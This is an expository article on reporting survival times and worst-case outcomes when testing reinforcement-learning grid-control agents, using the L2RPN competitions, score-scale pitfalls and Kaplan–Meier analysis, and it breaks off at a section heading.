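# Reporting Survival Time and Worst-Case Outcomes When Evaluating Safety-Critical Control Agents

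## Control agents, test episodes and failures

A control agent is a program that repeatedly observes a physical or simulated system and chooses the next action. Control agents steer cars, keep walking robots upright and reroute electricity through power grids. An agent is safety-critical if its mistakes can injure people or cut off a service they depend on. Engineers test such agents over many separate runs, mostly in simulation, before anyone relies on them. They usually report the average result, but it can be good even if a few runs end in a collision or a blackout, so evaluators also look at how long the agent ran before it failed and how bad its worst runs were.

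One run is an episode, or rollout. It lasts from a starting condition until the agent fails or reaches a time limit, the horizon. The agent's policy is the rule that turns each observation into an action. Engineers write some policies by hand and obtain others by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which the agent receives a number, the reward, after each action. The rewards of one episode add up to its return, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return. More exactly, as van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, explain in their survey of grid-control agents, training maximises the expected discounted return. For an episode whose last step is $T$, this equals

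$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_0$ is the reward for the first action, $r_1$ the reward for the second and so on, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. With their setting of 0.99, a reward a hundred decisions away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a disaster that occurs in one episode in a thousand contributes a thousandth of its penalty to the average.

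Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the most common algorithm in grid control. It runs a batch of episodes, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those actions somewhat more probable. The reward determines which actions count as better, and designers define it differently. One agent in the survey receives 1 for every step survived, while another receives 500 for finishing an episode and loses 300 when the grid collapses. Returns from two such studies are not on the same scale, but steps survived can be compared if both tests use the same conditions.

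A finished agent is rarely just a neural network. Every grid agent that van der Sar and colleagues compared also follows hand-written rules, typically including one that keeps the neural network idle until a power line nears its limit. A test result applies to the neural network and the rules together, and changing a rule makes a different agent.

### The running case: Grid2Op and L2RPN

RTE, the company that operates the French transmission grid, started the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions (L2RPN) in 2019 and has run them since 2020 on Grid2Op, its open-source grid simulator. The task is to keep electricity flowing to every consumer. A scenario sets the external conditions through time series of generation and demand, often with a maintenance schedule. The simulator advances in five-minute steps, so a day has 288 steps and a one-week scenario has 2,016 (Serré, Boguslawski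 and colleagues, 2022, *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*).

At each step the agent can do nothing, switch a line on or off, or regroup the connections inside a substation so that power takes another path. Later competitions also let it change generator output and use batteries. The grid for the 2022 competition has 118 substations and 186 lines, and there are more than 70,000 regrouping actions alone.

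A power line disconnects if it carries more than its limit for three consecutive steps (Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2024, *HUGO*). For example, a line at 102% of its limit at 10:00, 10:05 and 10:10 then disconnects, and its power spreads over the neighbouring lines, which may exceed their own limits and disconnect in turn. By default the line stays disconnected for ten steps, or fifty minutes, according to Grid2Op's *Parameters* documentation page. A line disconnects immediately if its load exceeds a set multiple of its limit.

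A "game over" ends an episode early. Under the official rules of the 2020 competition, described in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), this happens when the grid no longer meets total demand, meaning that consumers at some substation lose supply. Lehna and colleagues give a longer list for the 2022 environment. There, an episode can end because of a cascade of disconnections, the loss of a single generator or load, or a split of the grid into islands. It also ends when the program that computes the power flows finds no solution, which sometimes happens when an agent has moved the grid far from its original layout.

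Some environments add an adversary. Real operators plan for the sudden loss of any one component, and *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes an adversary that imitates such losses. Once every 24 hours, at a random time, it disconnects one line for four hours, during which the agent cannot reconnect it. The adversary picks from a list of ten lines and is more likely to pick those carrying more than their usual load. A one-week episode therefore contains at most seven attacks.

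### Training runs, scenarios and luck

Two test results on this simulator can differ for several reasons, and an unexplained "plus or minus" after an average does not show which source of variation it measures. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) separates variation within a training run, across training runs, and across rollouts of a fixed policy, and proposes measures of spread and risk for each. For a safety case, it helps to divide the variation across rollouts further, into differences between scenarios and differences between repeats of the same scenario.

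A training seed sets the network's initial weights and the random choices made during training, so the same code can produce a noticeably better or worse policy with a different seed. Variation across training runs shows whether the training method is dependable. Van der Sar and colleagues trained each of their PPO agents with five seeds and reported the average. In the plain 14-substation environment, their baseline completed 78.6% of its test episodes. That average could come from five policies of similar quality, or from four that complete 98 or 99% of their episodes and a fifth that completes none. An operator who plans to retrain the agent whenever the grid changes needs to know which is closer to the truth, but one who will deploy a single finished policy needs only that policy's results.

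Performance rises and falls during a training run, so it matters when developers take the policy from it. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports that its agent, which searches several moves ahead, survived an average of 7,937 out of 8,064 steps (98.43%). This figure is the mean of the best points reached in four training runs. The reported standard deviation of 515 steps describes the spread over 101 scenarios, not the variation between the four runs.

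Comparing results across scenarios shows the conditions in which an agent fails. In the 2020 competition, all the leading agents handled some weeks equally well, only one or two survived others, and none survived the rest. In the track with the adversary, there were nine test weeks, out of 24, that no agent finished. Marot and colleagues found that almost all of the nine fell in winter, when consumption is higher and the lines have less spare capacity. An operator can act on this pattern, which an average over the year would not show, for instance by keeping a human in charge from December to February.

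The remaining variation comes from luck, since the same policy can perform differently in the same scenario when the test seed changes. In Grid2Op, the test seed determines, among other things, when the adversary attacks and which line it disconnects. In one December week, the winning agent withstood a morning attack on a very high-voltage line by making twenty changes to the grid within four hours, in sequences that Marot and colleagues consider beyond what human operators can work out. It then failed under a later attack that they think a human could most probably have handled. If the attacks had come at other hours, the same agent might have survived the week or failed on the first day.

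Lehna and colleagues measured how much scores vary with the test seed by running each agent on 52 week-long scenarios with 20 seeds, for a total of 1,040 episodes per agent. Their new agent averaged 41.3 on the L2RPN score, which mainly rewards survival, and its predecessor averaged 37.1. The standard deviations of these averages across seeds were 3.0 and 4.5, respectively. Assuming the two sets of results are independent and roughly normally distributed, a comparison using one random seed per agent would have ranked the older agent higher about one time in five. The new agent completed 17 of the 52 scenarios in at least half of its attempts, while an agent that never acts completed none. All 20 seeds tested the same trained networks, so the spread across seeds doesn't show how much results would vary if the agents were retrained.

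The evaluator partly decides which parts of an episode are fixed conditions and which are left to chance. For example, writing a fixed schedule of attacks into the scenario makes the attacks a condition, like the weather. If nothing random remains in the simulator or the policy, every repeat of an episode gives the same result, so a hundred repeats provide no more information than one.

### Deciding what counts as failure

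The evaluator should define failure before the first test run, because afterwards it is too easy to find a reason to exclude an inconvenient episode. The first choice is between a terminal event and a constraint violation. A terminal event, such as a blackout, a collision or a fall, ends the episode. A violation, such as a line above its limit or a car over the speed limit, can occur many times in an episode that otherwise goes well. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) further distinguishes instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every moment, from cumulative ones, which cap the total over an episode. It describes instantaneous constraints as closer to what power systems require, though existing training methods handle cumulative ones more easily.

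The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. In the 14-substation tests without an adversary, van der Sar and colleagues also ran a "greedy" agent, which simulates every available action one step ahead and takes the best. It completed all its episodes and spent 0.014% of the time with an overloaded line. The PPO baseline spent only 0.008% of the time overloaded, but more than a fifth of its episodes ended in failure. PPO would therefore rank higher on violations alone. A likely reason is that the greedy agent had overloads during difficult hours that the PPO episodes never reached. Evaluations should therefore report survival results alongside violation counts.

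What counts as a blackout also depends on the simulator's settings. The Grid2Op documentation gives the example of a generator fleet that can raise its output by at most 100 megawatts in one step. If an agent's combined orders would require 110, the episode ends in a game over by default, but an optional setting reduces the increase to 100 and lets the episode continue. Users can also turn off the disconnection of overloaded lines. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op*, environments since version 1.11.0 can let an episode continue after an agent disconnects a load or a generator, which used to end it. The same agent may fail in one configuration and survive the same week in another, so a failure rate means little without the software version and settings that produced it. The evaluator also has to decide how to treat episodes that stop because the power-flow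 computation found no solution. Counting them as failures is cautious, but a separate tally shows how many there were.

Survival results also depend on the horizon, the number of steps after which a test episode is stopped. Studies on simulated grids have used horizons of 2,016 steps (one week), 6,048 (three weeks) and 8,064 (four weeks). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) used the shortest among the recent examples, 200 steps, which is less than 17 hours and does not cover a full daily cycle of demand. A short horizon makes weak agents look better than they are. In the three-week tests of *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), an agent that does nothing had a median survival of 1,087 steps, so with a limit of 200, at least half of its episodes would have counted as complete successes. Reaching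 the horizon shows only that the agent had not failed by then, which statisticians call censoring. The horizon should therefore cover the period for which the agent will run without a reset, or at least the cycles of load and weather that put it under strain.

At a minimum, test scenarios should be ones the agent has not trained on. Van der Sar and colleagues set aside 10% of their scenarios for tests during development and another 10% for the final comparison. The 2020 competition used a hidden final set for the same purpose, and one team that had tuned its agent too closely to the earlier feedback lost ten points on it.

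Held-out scenarios from the same generator as the training data show only how the agent handles conditions similar to those it trained on. The organisers of the 2020 competition instead picked 24 weeks, two from each month, to cover the various problems that operators face. This selection works well for finding weaknesses, but because the weeks were not drawn at random, the share of them that an agent fails is not an estimate of how often it would cause a blackout in a real year.

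In the competition's second track, which varied the share of renewable energy, Marot and colleagues concluded that three of the week-long scenarios were probably infeasible because they began with many lines already overloaded and gave the agent no chance to prepare. They recommend filtering out such scenarios in future. An infeasible scenario has little effect on a comparison of two agents over the same weeks, since both fail it, but it distorts an absolute failure rate. In practice, it is often hard to tell in advance which scenarios are feasible.

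Whether the test includes an adversary can matter more than anything else on this list. When van der Sar and colleagues added an adversary, the greedy agent went from completing every episode to completing none, and the PPO baseline also fell to zero. The two agents then had equal completion rates but different survival times, with the greedy agent lasting for 9.0% of the horizon on average and PPO for 4.7%.

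### Reading a skewed distribution

Survival times rarely follow a symmetrical bell curve. The study of policy distillation tested a decision tree, a simple model trained to reproduce the behaviour of a more complex policy, on 100 episodes of at most 6,048 steps, or three weeks. Fifty-nine episodes reached that limit. The other 41 ended at various earlier points, after an average of about 2,830 steps, a little under ten days.

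The mean is the height all the bars would have if they were levelled out, here 4,728 steps. The median is the height at the middle of the row, here the ceiling of 6,048 steps. Other quantiles are the heights at other positions in the row. The 5% quantile, for example, is the height near the fifth bar from the left, and the worst 5% of episodes lie below it. The low bars at that end make up the lower tail, and here they pull the mean well below the median. The agent that does nothing has the opposite skew. Most of its bars are short, only three reach the ceiling, and its mean of 1,584 steps is above its median of 1,087.

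## How an average score hides failures

Suppose two agents each run a power grid for 100 one-week test episodes. Agent A scores 80 in every episode. Agent B scores 84 in 95 episodes and 4 in the other five, which all end in a blackout. B's average is also 80, because (95 × 84 + 5 × 4) / 100 = 80. Someone who reads only the averages would call this a tie, but someone responsible for the grid would want to know about the five blackouts and would probably choose A.

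### How failures disappear from an average

Good weeks offset bad ones in B's average, but they don't help the people who lost power. Each blackout puts B 76 points behind A, and B makes up the difference by scoring 4 points more than A in each of nineteen ordinary weeks.

The same thing happens with agents trained specifically to be safe. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested simulated robots that incur a cost for every time step in which they break a safety rule. The training methods they examined are mostly designed to keep the average cost per episode within a limit, here 25. On one task, PointPush1, an agent averaged 20, but its worst ten episodes out of a hundred averaged 204. Those ten episodes contribute about 20 to the overall average, so they account for nearly all of the cost, and the other ninety had almost no violations. (These figures are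 averages over three training runs, which differed a lot.) A low average isn't always misleading, though. On a running task, the same algorithm had a cost of zero both on average and in the worst tenth of episodes.

Many scores also have a floor, which limits how much a disaster can lower the average. On a scale from 0 to 100, a blackout of a whole country scores no lower than 0. Suppose a second agent matches B except that, in the five blackout weeks, it keeps the power on but runs the grid so wastefully that it scores 4 each week. It would have the same average as B and the same full list of scores. Only a separate count of blackouts would distinguish the two agents.

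Rare failures barely change the average. An agent that scores 84 in each of 999 episodes and 4 in another averages 83.92. That 0.08-point drop would be too small to notice next to the variation of several points between test seeds that Lehna and colleagues found.

Evaluators often average scores over all scenarios before measuring how much they vary between test seeds, which can also hide consistent failures. Consider an agent that always scores 80 on 40 of 50 scenarios and always fails the other ten with a score of 0. It averages 64 with every seed, so the reported standard deviation is zero. Another agent has a one in five chance of failing each scenario. It also averages 64, but with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The first agent looks more dependable, even though it fails the same ten scenarios every time.

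The best agent of Lehna and colleagues had an average score between 39.4 and 43.7 for the middle half of its seeds. That range is narrow, but the agent usually failed in two thirds of the scenarios. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) summarises eight agents in the same format. The agent that does nothing has the smallest standard deviation, 0.00, because the scale sets its score to zero.

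Finally, a short test may contain no failure. If B's long-run failure rate is 5%, a ten-episode test has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of containing no blackout. B's reported average is then 84, which is higher than A's.

### The L2RPN score

The score used in the L2RPN competitions combines several of these effects. It gives researchers a common scale even though their reward functions differ. According to van der Sar and colleagues, an agent that does nothing scores 0 in each scenario, and one that does worse scores below 0, down to −100 for an immediate blackout. An agent earns 80 points for completing the scenario and up to 20 more for keeping operating costs low. The final score is the average over all scenarios.

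RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.l2rpn_2020_scores* shows how each episode is scored. The program adds up the agent's operating costs. After a blackout, it also adds the cost of all demand in the rest of the scenario, at the price of the most expensive generator. It then converts the total into points by linear interpolation between reference costs. The cost of a do-nothing run corresponds to 0 points, the cost of a blackout from the first step to −100, and the cost of a run in which overloaded lines never disconnect to 80.

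If demand is constant and every agent has the same running costs per step, the calculation reduces to a simple formula. Let $T$ be the length of the scenario, $d$ the step at which the do-nothing agent fails and $n$ the step at which the tested agent fails. Then

$$S = \begin{cases} 80\,\dfrac{n-d}{T-d} & \text{if } n \ge d \\[2ex] -100\,\dfrac{d-n}{d} & \text{if } n < d \end{cases}$$

In a one-week scenario of 2,016 steps where doing nothing leads to a blackout after 229 steps (19 hours, the median in Lehna and colleagues' tests), an agent that blacks out the grid 24 hours before the end scores 67. If the blackout comes one hour before the end, the agent scores 79.5, half a point less than an agent that completes the week. The number of points lost to a blackout therefore depends on when the test happens to stop. Consumers are affected by how long the power stays off, which has nothing to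 do with the time left in the scenario.

Serré and colleagues write that an agent that completes a scenario always scores better than one that does not, because a blackout costs much more than anything else. This is plausible for early blackouts. But a blackout with an hour to go is charged only for that hour's demand, and an agent that completed the week could have spent more than that on changes to generation. The scale is also much steeper just below zero. In the example, failing an hour earlier lowers the score by about 5 points there, but by only half a point just above zero. Marot and colleagues concluded that the scale was sometimes too harsh near zero, where agents could lose up to 20 points over a few time steps.

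Even if each scenario's score were reasonable, the average over scenarios would still be ambiguous. The table shows three agents that each average 40 over 24 weeks like the one above.

| Completed weeks | Blackouts | Time of each blackout | Score per blackout week | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | after about 11 hours | −40 | 40 |
| 12 | 12 | after about 19 hours | 0 | 40 |
| 0 | 24 | after almost 4 days | 40 | 40 |

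The first agent completes two thirds of its weeks and the last completes none. They would also need different remedies. When the first agent fails, it fails so early that it does worse than an agent that never acts, which suggests that its own actions cause the blackouts. The last agent runs for days before failing.

The winner of the 2020 competition's track with the adversary averaged 59.26 points per week, but that score doesn't show that at least nine of its 24 weeks ended in a blackout. No agent finished those nine weeks, and none earned any of the extra points for low costs. The winner therefore completed at most 15 weeks at 80 points each, which adds at most 50 points to the 24-week average. The remaining 9 points or more must have come from weeks that ended in a blackout, at an average of about 25 points or more for each of those weeks.

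A bug in the published scoring code may explain the missing extra points. The program is supposed to calculate energy losses as generation minus demand, but the line that should fetch generation fetches demand a second time. The losses therefore come out as zero, and only a grid that costs nothing to run would earn 100.

A score of 0 is ambiguous even for a single episode. If the do-nothing agent completes a scenario, the program uses a different scale, on which completion at the do-nothing agent's cost scores 0 instead of 80. A competitor raised this in a forum post (djmax008 (2020), in *0 Score Issue*) after an agent completed a scenario without a blackout and scored 0. An organiser replied that this was intended, since doing nothing would have worked equally well. An agent can thus score 0 for completing an easy week and 79 for a hard week that ends in a late blackout.

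Later competitions kept much of this. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.l2rpn_wcci_2022_scores* reuses the 2020 program with a new cost function. For the 2023 edition, RTE (2023) made the operating score only 60% of the total, with 25% for the agent's ability to judge when it needs help and 15% for the use of renewable energy. A drop from 80 to 0 in the operating score therefore lowers the total by 48 points, before any effect on the other two parts.

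### Do learned controllers really behave like agent B?

A and B are invented. The average would be a fair summary if real trained agents performed about equally well in every episode. Two studies from 2023 tested whether they do, using simulated walking and running robots. Both used training algorithms that were standard at the time, so their exact numbers are weak evidence about current systems, but the studies are still useful because they examined whole distributions of returns.

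Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured how much a policy's return changes after one more training step. They took 600 policies from different stages of training with three algorithms, TD3, SAC and PPO. They made 1,000 versions of each policy, each with a single update on a different batch of data, and ran each version for up to 1,000 time steps. The simulator and the policies were deterministic and all runs started from the same state, so any difference in return between versions of the same policy came from the update.

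Policies with similar average returns had very different return distributions. Some gave nearly the same return after every update. Others had a long lower tail, which the researchers measured as the probability that the return falls below half of its most common value. For many policies this probability was above zero, reaching roughly 10%. The researchers call the surroundings of such a policy a noisy neighbourhood. In one example, a one-legged hopping robot had learned a curved gait that was sometimes faster than an upright one but made the robot fall more often.

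To find out where the low returns came from, Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failed runs from the same neighbourhood. Both kinds of run usually collected reward at almost the same rate until the robot in the failed run made a sudden misstep. The two-legged walker fell, which ended the episode. The running robot got stuck in a position where it earned almost nothing, although it sometimes recovered. The low returns therefore came from sudden failures rather than generally poor control, and agent B fails in the same way.

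This result doesn't show how often a finished policy fails, because every run used a slightly different policy. It matters more directly for an agent that keeps learning in operation, or that engineers retrain from time to time, than for one whose network is frozen before deployment and never goes through these updates. It also suggests that some policies are close to failing. Rahn and colleagues suspect that these policies would cope less well with other disturbances, but they did not test that.

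They also found that very low returns can be made less likely without much loss of average return. Their procedure rejects any update that makes the worst outcomes clearly worse. It reduced the probability of very low returns within 40 training steps, but it needs many test runs. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) tried a method that needs fewer runs. It trains a network to predict the distribution of returns and penalises situations where the network predicts extreme outcomes. For the two-legged walker, the standard deviation of returns after an update fell from 799 to 196 at a comparable average, but for the running robot it rose from 265 to 413.

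The other 2023 study, *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully), ran repeated episodes of each fixed policy, which is closer to an acceptance test. It introduces the problem with an imaginary robot cook. One policy makes a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs on the other days, about once a week. Another makes a decent breakfast every day. Their expected returns are equal, but most people would prefer the second.

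Flageat and colleagues trained two simulated robots with four algorithms, ten times each, and ran every final policy 256 times under random disturbances. With noise in the actions of a four-legged robot, policies trained with SAC had a typical return of 6,752, higher than the 4,349 for policies from an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of a policy and moves towards the better ones. But the SAC policies were far less consistent. Half of their episodes were more than about 119 points from the median, compared with 0.9 points for the evolution strategy.

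To choose between such policies, they propose a lower confidence bound,

$$\mathrm{LCB}(\pi) = P_\pi - \alpha\,\sigma_\pi$$

where $P_\pi$ is the average return of policy $\pi$, $\sigma_\pi$ is a measure of spread and $\alpha$ is a weight that the user chooses. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary average. In the example, the evolution strategy overtakes SAC once $\alpha$ is above about 20. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but it gives little guidance on the right weight. Flageat and colleagues used 2,000 for one robot and 200 for the other.

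For safety, the choice of $\sigma_\pi$ matters more than the weight. The default is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the episode scores from their median. A few outliers hardly affect it, which is why it is the default, but in a safety test the outliers may be the failures. Agent B scores exactly its median of 84 in 95 of its 100 episodes. Its median absolute deviation is therefore zero, like A's, and both agents score 80 whatever the weight. The robot cook's deviation would also be zero if all its superb breakfasts scored the same.

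The paper's appendix also gives results with the standard deviation, which does separate A from B. B's standard deviation is 17.4, so with $\alpha = 1$ its lower confidence bound is 62.6, against 80 for A. But unusually high scores raise the standard deviation just as unusually low ones do. An agent that scores 76 in 95 episodes and 156 in five also averages 80 with a standard deviation of 17.4, so it gets the same bound as B without a single bad episode. The lower confidence bound is a reasonable way to prefer consistent agents, but finding out about failures requires looking directly at the low end of the distribution.

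### If the reward prices failure correctly

Expected utility theory provides a serious argument for keeping the average. In this theory, a person whose preferences between risky options meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they gave each outcome a number, its utility, and always chose the option with the highest average utility. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that the return of an episode plays the role of utility in reinforcement learning. If the return correctly measures how good or bad each episode is, the expected return is the right criterion, even for someone averse to risk, because the returns already reflect that aversion. If the harm from five blackouts outweighs the benefit of 95 slightly cheaper weeks, then 4 was the wrong score for a blackout.

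The theory also provides a way to find the right score. Suppose an operator would accept a 4-point improvement in ordinary weeks, from 80 to 84, if the probability of a blackout were no higher than $q$ per week. At exactly that probability the two options are equally good, so the score $F$ for a blackout must satisfy

$$80 = (1-q)\cdot 84 + q\,F, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad F = 84 - \frac{4}{q}$$

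With $q$ at 5%, $F$ is 4, the score in the original example. An operator who would tolerate only one blackout in 10,000 weeks must set $F$ to −39,916. Agent B then averages about −1,916, far below agent A.

A regulator may set a maximum failure rate that an agent must meet whatever its average score. Where no such limit applies, the average score is enough to judge an agent if it includes every harm that matters, penalizes failure as heavily as the operator's tolerance for risk implies, and is measured accurately. In practice, all three conditions often fail.

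The L2RPN score leaves out much of the harm a blackout causes. It values lost supply at the price of generating it, although a hospital or a factory loses far more from a missing megawatt-hour than a power station would have charged. The score also can't fall below −100, so an agent can black out the grid immediately in one week out of 46 and still average 80 if it scores 84 in the others. An operator who thinks a blackout should count for more can't give it a lower score.

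Knox and colleagues checked whether published reward functions for self-driving cars penalise collisions sensibly. For nine of them, they could calculate the return of a car that crashes halfway to its destination and of one that stays parked. In seven, the car that crashed got the higher return. They also calculated how many kilometres a car must average between collisions for driving to score better than staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, a car could reach that threshold while crashing 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes matter less.

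One reason for such small penalties is that a car penalized heavily for every crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, but someone still has to know the true value. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the industry's safety standards, including ISO 26262, contain no definition of safety that designers could turn into a reward.

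*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests policies for spacecraft that inspect other satellites. The policy trained for the highest average return ended with a negative return, which the paper counts as a mission loss, in 12.9% of runs. A policy also trained to avoid variation in return lost 7.5% of missions, and its worst return in 12,000 runs was −14.8, compared with −22.6 for the first policy. Its average return was about a quarter lower. If the returns reflect how bad a lost mission is for the operator, the first policy is better despite its extra losses. An operator who would still prefer the second policy is therefore using returns that don't reflect how bad a loss is.

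A penalty large enough to reflect the harm of a rare failure makes the average score harder to estimate accurately. Consider an agent that scores 84 in ordinary weeks and blacks out the grid once in 10,000 weeks, with each blackout week scored at −39,916. Its true average is 80. A test of 1,000 one-week episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no blackout, which gives an average of 84. With exactly one blackout, the average is 44. No test of this length can give an average between those two values, and the larger the penalty, the more the result depends on whether a failure occurs during the test. Evaluators should therefore report the number of failures, the number of episodes and the penalty per failure separately, so that an operator who assigns a different penalty can recalculate the average.

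## Measuring how long an agent survives

A count of failures does not distinguish a blackout in the first hour from one on the twentieth day. The difference matters to an operator, because engineers could check and reset an agent every few days if it reliably ran for two weeks. Evaluators cannot simply average the failure times, because an episode that reaches its horizon has none. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, accounts for both the timing of failures and the episodes that end without one. Medical researchers use it for trials that end while some patients are still alive.

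### Survival, hazard and the Kaplan–Meier estimator

Let $T$ be the number of steps an agent runs before it fails. The survival function

$$S(t) = P(T > t)$$

is the probability that the agent is still running after $t$ steps. It can only stay level or fall as $t$ grows. The hazard $h_j$ is the probability that the agent fails during interval $j$, which may be a step, a day or a week, given that it was still running when the interval began. To survive several intervals an agent has to get through each in turn, so survival is a product, as *Survival prediction models* sets out:

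$$S(t_k) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_k)$$

Here $t_k$ is the end of interval $k$. With a constant hazard of 10% a week, 90% of episodes are still running after one week, 81% after two and about 73% after three. The share of all episodes that fail in a given week drops from 10% in the first week to 8.1% in the third because fewer episodes are still running, not because the agent has become safer.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator replaces each hazard with the observed share of failures. If $n_j$ episodes are running at the start of interval $j$ and $d_j$ of them fail during it, the estimate is

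$$\hat S(t_k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{n_j - d_j}{n_j}$$

*A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the calculation with 100 cancer patients, of whom five die after one year and ten more after two. The estimated two-year survival is 95/100 × 85/95, or 85%. The two 95s cancel, which leaves the number alive at the end divided by the number at the start. The intermediate counts cancel in the same way in any test where every surviving episode stops at the same horizon. For most published grid tests, the Kaplan–Meier curve is therefore the share of episodes still running, and it can be drawn in a spreadsheet.

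The Kaplan–Meier estimator is useful when episodes stop at different times for reasons other than failure. Suppose an agent starts 100 scenarios and ten fail in the first week. The data for 40 of the 90 survivors end there, and ten of the remaining 50 fail in the second week. The estimated two-week survival is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Counting the 40 short scenarios as two-week survivors would give 80%. Leaving them out would give 67%, which is too low because it removes only scenarios that survived the first week.

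All this assumes that censoring is uninformative. *Survival Analysis Part I* explains that, for patients, this means those who drop out of observation have the same prospects as those who remain. Stopping every episode at a common horizon satisfies the assumption, but having a human supervisor take over when the grid looks close to collapse violates it. An evaluator who treats such takeovers as ordinary censoring assumes that the interrupted episodes would have gone on as well as the rest, when many would have failed within minutes. It is safer to count a takeover as a failure or report it as a separate outcome.

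Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, makes a similar distinction in tests of a real robot arm that moves objects between bins. The event is a successful placement, so the curve shows how long the arm takes to place an object. Arkhangelskiy censors a run that times out while the arm is still working, but counts an object that falls out of reach as a placement that never succeeds, because censoring it would imply that the arm might still have placed it.

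A single number for the whole curve is the restricted mean survival time (RMST), which Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend for clinical trials. It is the average survival time when every time above the horizon $H$ counts as $H$:

$$\mathrm{RMST}(H) = \mathbb{E}[\min(T, H)] = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} S(t)$$

The sum is the area under the survival curve up to the horizon, and the difference between two agents is the area between their curves. If no run is censored before $H$, the estimate equals the ordinary mean of the recorded step counts. The "mean survival" in a grid study is therefore usually a restricted mean, even if the study doesn't call it that, and it has little meaning unless the horizon is also given.

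Two different curves can enclose the same area. One agent might fail at once in 20% of episodes and complete the rest, while another always reaches 60% of the horizon and then fails in half of its episodes. Both have a restricted mean of 80% of the horizon, but the first completes 80% of its episodes and the second only 50%. If the test had stopped halfway, the second agent would have had no failures. Arkhangelskiy found a disagreement of this kind among four robot-control models, where ACT came third by restricted mean time but first by the probability of placing an object faster than a human operator. Readers can see such crossings if a study publishes the curves, but they need a separate test to judge whether a gap between two curves could be due to chance.

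### A neural controller and the tree distilled from it

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* reports enough numbers to carry out most of this analysis. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a neural controller with PPO for 200,000 steps on the 14-substation grid. They then recorded its choices when at least one line was above 85% of its limit and fitted a decision tree with at most 100 leaves to those choices. In new situations, the tree picked the neural controller's preferred action 78% of the time. They ran both controllers and an agent that does nothing on the same 100 three-week episodes, with no adversary.

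| | Does nothing | Neural controller | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running after 1 week | 26 | 72 | 85 |
| Running after 2 weeks | 8 | 53 | 72 |
| Running after 3 weeks | 3 | 37 | 59 |
| Hazard in week 1 | 74% | 28% | 15% |
| Hazard in week 2 | 69% | 26% | 15% |
| Hazard in week 3 | 63% | 30% | 18% |
| Restricted mean (steps) | 1,584 | 3,884 | 4,728 |
| Median (steps) | 1,087 | 4,549 | 6,048 |
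| Mean reward | 1,821 | 4,530 | 5,584 |
| Lowest reward | −9 | 590 | 596 |

The hazards follow from the first three rows. The neural controller's risk stayed roughly level over the first three weeks, with hazards of 28/100, 19/72 and 16/53, where each denominator is the number of episodes still running at the start of the week. Its weekly losses fell from 28 to 19 to 16 mainly because fewer episodes were left to fail. The tree's hazards were 15/100, 13/85 and 13/72, a little over half the neural controller's in each week.

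On average, the tree ran for 16.4 of the 21 days and the neural controller for 13.5. The tree's advantage of almost three days, or 22%, depends on the length of the test. If failures within a week are spread evenly, its advantage over the first week alone is only about 8%, because both controllers survive that long in most episodes.

Dividing the number of steps by the number of failures gives a rate that is easier to apply to other horizons. The neural controller failed 63 times in 388,372 steps, or once every 21 days of operation. The tree failed 41 times in 472,802 steps, or once every 40 days. If each controller had failed at a constant rate, the neural controller would have had about 72, 52 and 37 episodes still running at the three milestones, and the tree about 84, 70 and 59. These estimates are very close to the actual counts. The agreement in the third week is partly built in, since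 the rates come from the same data, but the estimates for the first two weeks could have been further off.

If the hazard is constant, survival falls exponentially and the agent has a half-life, a fixed period that it always has an even chance of surviving, however long it has already run. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model for AI agents on software and research tasks, with task length measured by the time a person would need. Applied to the grid, the model gives the neural controller a half-life of about 15 days, close to its observed median of 15.8. The tree's would be about 28 days, an extrapolation beyond the three-week horizon. The model also gives the tree a chance of roughly one in 9,000 of running for a year without a blackout. No three-week test can confirm that figure, but it suggests that the 59 completed episodes are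 weak evidence of long-term reliability.

### Why the pooled hazard can mislead

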